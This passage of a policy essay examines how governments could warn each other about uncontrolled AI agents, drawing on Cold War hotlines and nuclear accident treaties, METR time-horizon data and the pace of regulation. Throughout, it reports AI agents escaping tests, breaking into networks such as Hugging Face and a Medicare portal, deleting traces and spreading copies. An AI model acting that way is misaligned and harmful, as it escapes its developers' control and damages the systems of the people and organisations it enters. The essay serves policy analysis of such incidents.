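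An example with invented numbers shows what makes a warning believable. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect the Americans to send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents, and to send a false one as cover for 30 per cent of attacks.

- After a warning, the chance that it was an accident is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent.
- If the warning contains details that an attacker would give away only 5 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95 per cent.
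- If no warning comes, the chance of an accident is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5 per cent.

The second result supports including facts that the receiver can check and whose disclosure would hurt a real attacker, such as the full list of stolen accounts. The third is a danger that a successful channel would create. Once each side expects to hear about accidents, it begins to see silence as a sign of guilt, even though the developer may not have noticed the accident yet, as in the Medicare case.

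The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings. A government that found an intruding AI agent could send the addresses it had seen and ask whether the agent belonged to anyone on the other side. The other government might reply that it knew of no such agent, but its officials could then search developers' records for those addresses.

A government warning a rival about an uncontrolled AI agent would have to admit that the agent was still active and beyond its control. The rival would then have to decide whether to believe this. The two governments would also have to act at about the same time, because copies left running in one country could soon spread back to the other. Besides the warning, they would need a list of affected machines that both sides keep up to date, and someone in each country with the power to disconnect them.

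### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct line the following August. It used teleprinters, since text is easier to translate accurately than speech and gives leaders time to think. Operators tested it every hour. Each side supplied the coding tapes for its own messages, so neither had to reveal its best encryption methods.

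The United States and the Soviet Union first made serious use of the Moscow-Washington hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When American aircraft flew to help the USS *Liberty*, which Israeli forces had attacked by mistake, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were in the air. Soviet ships in the area could see whether the aircraft behaved as Washington had said. A state that receives a warning about an AI system can check it in the same way if it can compare the warning with its own network logs.

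States can make false statements over a hotline as easily as true ones. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use another crisis link, between their nuclear risk reduction centres, for serious cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia denied any interference, and the exchange did not settle whether it had interfered.

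Washington and Beijing have long had trouble getting answers from each other. Their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined his American counterpart's call when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The two governments also agreed on a hotline for cybercrime in 2015, but the accompanying talks lapsed after 2017.

### Incidents at Sea

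American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other in the 1960s, and some collided. A 1972 agreement gave their captains rules, such as signals to use and manoeuvres to avoid. The navies reported problems to each other through naval attachés, and officers met every year to review the incidents.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union worked partly because it required little. It didn't limit the number of ships, so no inspections were needed, and crews could photograph violations as they happened. Both navies risked losing sailors in collisions. Naval officers did most of the talking, which helped keep the annual meetings going when relations between the governments were bad. Serious incidents became rarer in the following years, although easing tensions in the early 1970s probably contributed.

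The 1998 maritime agreement between the United States and China provided more for consultations than for rules of conduct. Beijing cancelled those meetings in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024. A channel for AI specialists would be vulnerable to the same kind of interruption if either government treated contact as a favour it could withdraw.

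### Early notification of nuclear accidents

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days. It made a short announcement only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By September governments had adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a country to tell others at once about an accident if radiation that could affect another country's safety has crossed its borders or may do so. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by the likely cause, the characteristics of the release and a forecast of how it will spread. Countries can report directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and each names a contact point. They can mark some of the information as confidential.

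The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is weak because the country that has the accident decides whether it must report it, and faces no penalty for silence. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. No country reported an accident, and Russia denied that one of its plants was the source. Neighbours still knew that something had happened, because radioactive material drifts with the wind and is easy to detect. An AI agent would be harder for other countries to detect, because it leaves traces only on the machines it uses and may delete them.

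| | Hotline | Incidents at Sea | Nuclear convention | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When to use it** | When leaders choose | After a dangerous encounter | When radiation may cross a border | After an "incident", with no public definition |
| **Who communicates** | Leaders, through trained operators | Naval officers | National contact points and the IAEA | Not announced |
| **How the receiver can check** | Its own surveillance | Its crews' records and photographs | Radiation monitors | Its own network logs |
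| **Practice** | Hourly tests | Yearly reviews | Regular exercises | None announced |

The AI channel resembles the hotline in its politics and the nuclear convention in its subject. Its designers could learn most from the navies, which kept their rules narrow and let specialists discuss each case. They could also copy the hotline's hourly tests at almost no cost. A weekly practice alert about an invented AI agent would show within a month whether the receiving side had someone who could interpret a log file.

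### Wider forums

A channel between Washington and Beijing does nothing for other countries. It would not have brought Australia's Medicare warning any sooner, and an agent that spread around the world would affect many governments that neither side had thought to contact.

The UN Security Council heard from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, on 23 September 2026. The Council is the only international body that can bind every UN member, and in 2004 it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could in principle order every country to disconnect servers that an uncontrolled agent was using. But any of the five permanent members could veto the order, and drafting it would take days even if they all agreed.

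The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, also disagree about the UN's role. At a later Council debate on technology and conflict, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and warned against stretching the idea of national security, according to Elbalad News' Arabic-language report *الصين*. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

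Two newer UN bodies have more modest tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for all member states, with its first sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither could respond to an emergency, but the panel could help write the definition of an incident that the US-China texts lack. Both governments might accept a definition by scientists from many countries more readily than one written by either of them.

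State AI institutes from nine countries and the EU have formed an international network. Some members can test models better than others, but they have run joint tests, and some can examine developers' models before release. Chatham House, a British think tank, proposes that the network host teams of technical experts who would help diagnose an AI crisis across borders, much as the World Health Organization sends doctors to an outbreak. The scheme would begin with allies that already share intelligence. China is not a member of the network, so the teams would help Australia or Japan much sooner than they would help the United States and China trust each other's evidence.

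### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Chatham House also wants governments to draft agreements now so that they are ready in a crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. A full draft had existed for years before a deal became politically possible.

Such a draft would need a fixed core setting out the main duties, the technical terms and how to manage compliance. Other parts would be modular, so governments could pick those that suited the crisis. Existing institutions would have to be ready to carry it out. Governments could also agree in advance on "red lines" that would trigger particular procedures, such as threat reports when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon.

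Kigali is an imperfect comparison because it was not a response to a sudden emergency. The nuclear convention supports the proposal better. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting radiation releases in 1985, but few countries had noticed them. After Chernobyl, experts used them to draft a treaty in about four weeks.

Under Chatham House's approach, governments would put off the hardest questions, including enforcement, who pays and how much sovereignty states give up, until they are ready to approve the text. That makes drafting easier, but those arguments could then begin in the middle of an emergency. An agent that moves through a company's systems in 13 hours acts faster than governments can sign even a finished treaty, so they need to have the contact points, message form and practice alerts in use before an emergency. The drafts are better suited to the months after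 an attack, when governments are frightened enough to accept duties they had refused.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that either China or the United States is serious about cooperating. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said Beijing's aim in the year's summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", The Standard reports. Beijing could see an American offer to exchange testing methods while tightening chip controls as an attempt to find out how good Chinese models are. Each government might also suspect that the other would use a safety agreement to slow its rival's AI development while secretly continuing its own.

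A government that leads in AI also has little wish to bargain away its advantage. Bessent argued after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right about Trump's confidence, American support for the dialogue might fade as China catches up.

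These are strong arguments against agreements that limit what each side builds, since neither could easily check the other's compliance. They apply much less to warnings. A government that receives a list of network addresses in its own power company can check the logs, whatever it believes about the sender's models or motives. If the list is false, it loses a few hours' work. The sender also has a reason to warn the victim first, because the victim may otherwise find the intruder itself and assume the attack was deliberate.

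A warning still reveals that an American AI agent could break into that particular network, and the victim will then close a gap that American spies might have wanted to use. Governments will sometimes decide to stay silent to keep the gap open, especially when the damage is small and the victim seems unlikely to notice.

Removing an uncontrolled agent from both countries would require much more trust. Specialists might need a copy of the model to recognise it on other machines, and if it came from an American laboratory, sharing that copy would give China one of America's most valuable technologies. The two governments could begin by sharing less sensitive evidence, such as the agent's network traffic, the tools it had installed and digital fingerprints of its files. Each could then search its own territory and report how many machines it had disconnected. Neither could be sure, though,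 that the other had not kept a copy of the agent to study.

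## How far do institutions lag behind the technology?

The European Union proposed its AI Act more than five years before it began enforcing the law against developers of general-purpose models. The United States and China agreed on a channel for warnings almost three years after they agreed to discuss AI's risks. In recent years, the length of the tasks that leading AI models can complete has doubled about every four months. Governments are slower than the technology, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much the danger has grown.

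### How METR measures progress

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR, two of whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, publishes the best-known series. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length.
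2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates a task's length to the agent's chance of success. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

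*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's figures up to Claude Opus 4.6. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's November update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
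| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's first study found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019 but every three months in 2024, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Faisal gives about 3.6 months for the November update. Four months is therefore a cautious round figure for recent progress, and seven months describes the longer run.

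These measurements have become less certain as models have improved. METR (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR could estimate only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In May it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

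METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, though *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Models did badly on work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The work-week figure therefore describes work that someone can check, for example by seeing whether a program runs.

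Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the people it timed are a small, biased sample. This is a good reason not to take METR's time horizons literally, but the objection matters less for the trend. If METR's testers all took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be double its true length and the doubling time would stay the same. But an error that grew with the length of the task would distort the trend, and long tasks are the hardest to time.

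### How long governments take

If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. The table applies this to five intervals.

| Interval | Months | Growth at a seven-month doubling time | Growth at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law, signature (September 2025) to effect (January 2026) | 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| New York's law, final signature (March 2026) to effect (January 2027) | 9 | 2.4-fold | 4.8-fold |
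| EU AI Act, entry into force (August 2024) to enforcement against general-purpose models (August 2026) | 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| US-China talks, first agreement (November 2023) to agreement on a channel (September 2026) | 34 | 29-fold | 360-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal (April 2021) to the same enforcement date | 63 | 512-fold | Not applicable |

Horizons would double six times at the four-month rate over the 24 months that developers waited for enforcement of the AI Act. The table omits that rate for the 63-month interval because progress was slower in the early years.

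METR's own figures provide a check on the US-China interval. GPT-4 was the leading model when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, and OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra three weeks before Trump and Xi approved the channel. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 600-fold between the two models. METR measured them with different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the faster rate fits this period better.

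Some of the delay was useful. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the EU had moved faster, it might have had a law in force by then that did not cover the companies whose agents caused the incidents of 2026.

### Why danger does not grow 64-fold

A longer horizon raises an agent's chance of completing an attack, by an amount that depends on how long the attack would take a skilled person. If that time is *t* hours and the agent's horizon is *h* hours, a simple curve of the kind METR fits gives the agent a chance of success of *h*/(*h* + *t*). This is 50 per cent when *t* equals *h* and 80 per cent when *t* is a quarter of *h*.

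| Time the attack would take a skilled person | Chance of success with a 1-hour horizon | With a 64-hour horizon | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 86% | 99.7% | 1.2-fold |
| 20 hours | 5% | 76% | 16-fold |
| 1,000 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 60-fold |

Agents could already carry out the easiest attacks, and the hardest remain unlikely to succeed. The biggest change is in attacks of medium difficulty, which go from unlikely to likely to succeed. The harm still depends on what access people have given the agent and how well the victim defends itself. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a real network has staff who might notice an intruder and lock it out.

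Danger can also grow faster than the horizon, because a developer can run many agents at once. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking in, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The real chance would be lower because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, but agents can offset some of that reduction by sharing what they learn, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

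Evidence from real work suggests slower progress than METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own research. The length of task that OpenAI's models completed at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. This is the best available reason to doubt that models will soon do years of research by themselves. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks. Hacking is more like the checkable tasks on which models are improving fastest than like choosing a research topic, because an agent can usually tell at once whether a stolen password works.

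### Why governments are slow

Few people can assess a frontier model, and even specialists struggle to keep up. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, meaning the length of tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. After an update in May 2026, its public list still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A ministry with a handful of technical staff would take longer. Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote in spring 2026 that elected leaders do not understand the systems they are supposed to regulate.

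Companies also hold much of the information that officials would need. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its models had not yet doubled the pace of its research. It invited METR to examine the claim, and after 11 weeks METR concluded that progress at Anthropic was about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Three unreleased models were behind the recent gains. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning for this estimate from the public report, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Legislators trying to work out how much time they had to write a law would have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic had seen.

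Competition gives companies and governments a reason to put off restrictions. Kempe observes that American markets reward speed and scale but not international coordination. When Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. Much of a delay can be political. The US and China went 34 months after the Woodside meeting without a channel between them, then approved one five days after Bessent proposed it.

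Legislators also disagree about what to regulate. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and uncontrolled AI systems. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that calling all these bills "AI legislation" obscures the policy choices. It recommends that lawmakers specify the harm they want to prevent, what should guide the rule's design, and whom the rule should target. A rule on uncontrolled agents might target the developer, the customer who gave the agent access or the cloud company whose servers it uses.

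### What RAND's experts expected

In January and February 2025, RAND asked 24 American experts whether 11 kinds of legal and policy measure could encourage developers to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. It used the Delphi method, with three rounds of questions so that the experts could revise their views in light of the group's answers.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that a panel of experts had little optimism about any of the approaches it considered. The experts doubted that most were desirable or feasible, and by the end they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most. They saw the most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards, and the least in mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They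 thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

A larger Delphi study makes that timetable look worse. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The two panels answered different questions, but if both were right, several catastrophes could plausibly happen before Congress passed a comprehensive law.

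The RAND panel's forecast for Washington has held up so far, since the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The panel's preference for disclosure also matches the California and New York laws, which focus on reporting risks and incidents. There is less support for its faith in voluntary standards, because when OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June, staff were free to let the test continue.

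The study is an example of the lag. When the panel met, the best models had horizons of at most about an hour. By the time RAND published the results in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The experts also judged feasibility before any AI agent was known to have broken into a government website, and a serious incident can quickly change what politicians consider possible.

Other organisations can do some of the work in the meantime. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* examines how businesses and civil society can make up for some gaps in government action, for instance by managing technical risks and giving companies market incentives to be safe. However, the outside researchers who exposed the activity on the German wiki had no power to order anyone to stop.

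### Is the lag fatal?

Kempe fears the delay could be disastrous. He writes that the industrial revolution brought decades of upheaval and two world wars before governments built a stable international order, and that they may have less time to adapt to AI. But governments can also act in other ways, most of them faster than making laws and treaties.

Officials in the executive branch can act within weeks. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests 27 days after its enforcement powers began. Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations less than seven weeks after announcing the Medicare breach. With a doubling time of four months, AI systems' time horizons grow by only about 30 per cent in seven weeks.

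Responding quickly did not give these officials power, though. The AI Office could move quickly because legislators had spent years creating its powers, while Australia still has to pass new laws. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to make recommendations, long enough for AI time horizons to double again. In an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face, even a week is too long, so officials would have to rely on the powers and procedures they already had.

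### Planning for a crisis

Joel Predd, one of the RAND researchers behind the five national security problems, expects events to force governments to move faster. Chorev and Predd (2025) point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but had mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they might take. On this view, deciding in advance what to do in a crisis is more useful than arguing about when AGI will arrive. Some ideas that seem infeasible today will seem urgent once a crisis comes.

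The events of 2026 largely support this. A minor breach led to Australia's 18 recommendations, and OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule for alerts only after its agents had attacked another company. Few plans existed beforehand. In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that the US government prepare contingency plans for AI risks and create a working group to coordinate agencies. The government did not announce the Super Intelligence Force until 11 months later.

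Waiting for a crisis before making policy is dangerous because the first crisis might be too severe to learn from. Governments also tend to prepare for a repeat of the last incident. They therefore need to plan ahead, but they don't have to predict the exact attack. For example, a list of people who can disconnect a server, and a rehearsed way to reach them at night, would help whether an AI agent had escaped from a test or a criminal had released it.

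International organisations could prepare in the same way. Chatham House notes that they can use their own crisis procedures without waiting for states to agree on a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. This would be quicker than negotiating new duties, but it would help only with crises that fall within an organisation's mandate.

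### Resilience at any pace

Governments can also choose measures that help however fast AI develops. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They drew on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster during the race to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it.

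Brian Jackson, also at RAND, argues that resilience could even be a competitive advantage. He uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are closely connected. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents common, so what matters is the benefit left after subtracting the damage.

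An example with invented numbers shows how a late adopter could overtake an early one. Country A adopts advanced AI a year before country B, and each then gains 100 units a year from it. A loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse, while B loses only 25 because it has better backups and controls. *t* years after A's adoption, A has a net gain of 60*t* and B has 75(*t* − 1), so B moves ahead after five years. If A used its early lead to increase its annual gains, B would take longer to catch up or might never manage it. The argument is least convincing to people who expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

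Companies seem far from ready for frequent accidents. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, almost a quarter of firms already using AI were using agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Hugging Face's experience is more encouraging, because the company noticed its intruders, locked them out and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing who had sent them.

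Only some forms of resilience work when governments move slowly. A hospital's paper records and a power station's manual controls remain useful however capable AI becomes. Cyberdefences need constant improvement, because a better model can find flaws that an older one missed. Countering rivals' weapons, as Frelinger and Mueller propose, also means keeping up with what those weapons can do. Governments that want protection even when they are slow to act should therefore prioritise backups and manual controls.

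### Does AI spread slowly enough?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that institutions are running out of time. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between improving a model, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption depends on how quickly organisations can change, and it is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If AI follows a similar path, it will affect society much more slowly than the METR chart might suggest, and regulators will have time to learn from early problems.

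Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that adoption lags behind the technology. In May, when Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's range, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. A Deloitte survey found only limited use of agents, and OpenAI's research data showed slower progress on real work. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models had struggled with METR's open-ended tasks.

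Slow adoption protects people best from harms that require adoption, such as job losses or a power grid that depends on unreliable AI. It protects them much less from an agent that escapes while its developer is testing it. No hospital or ministry had to buy the models that attacked Hugging Face or entered the Medicare portal. AI is also spreading quickly inside the laboratories, where METR found that Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models to build those models' successors. Institutions may well have decades to adapt to AI in schools and offices, but they have already had too little time to prepare for agents escaping from tests.
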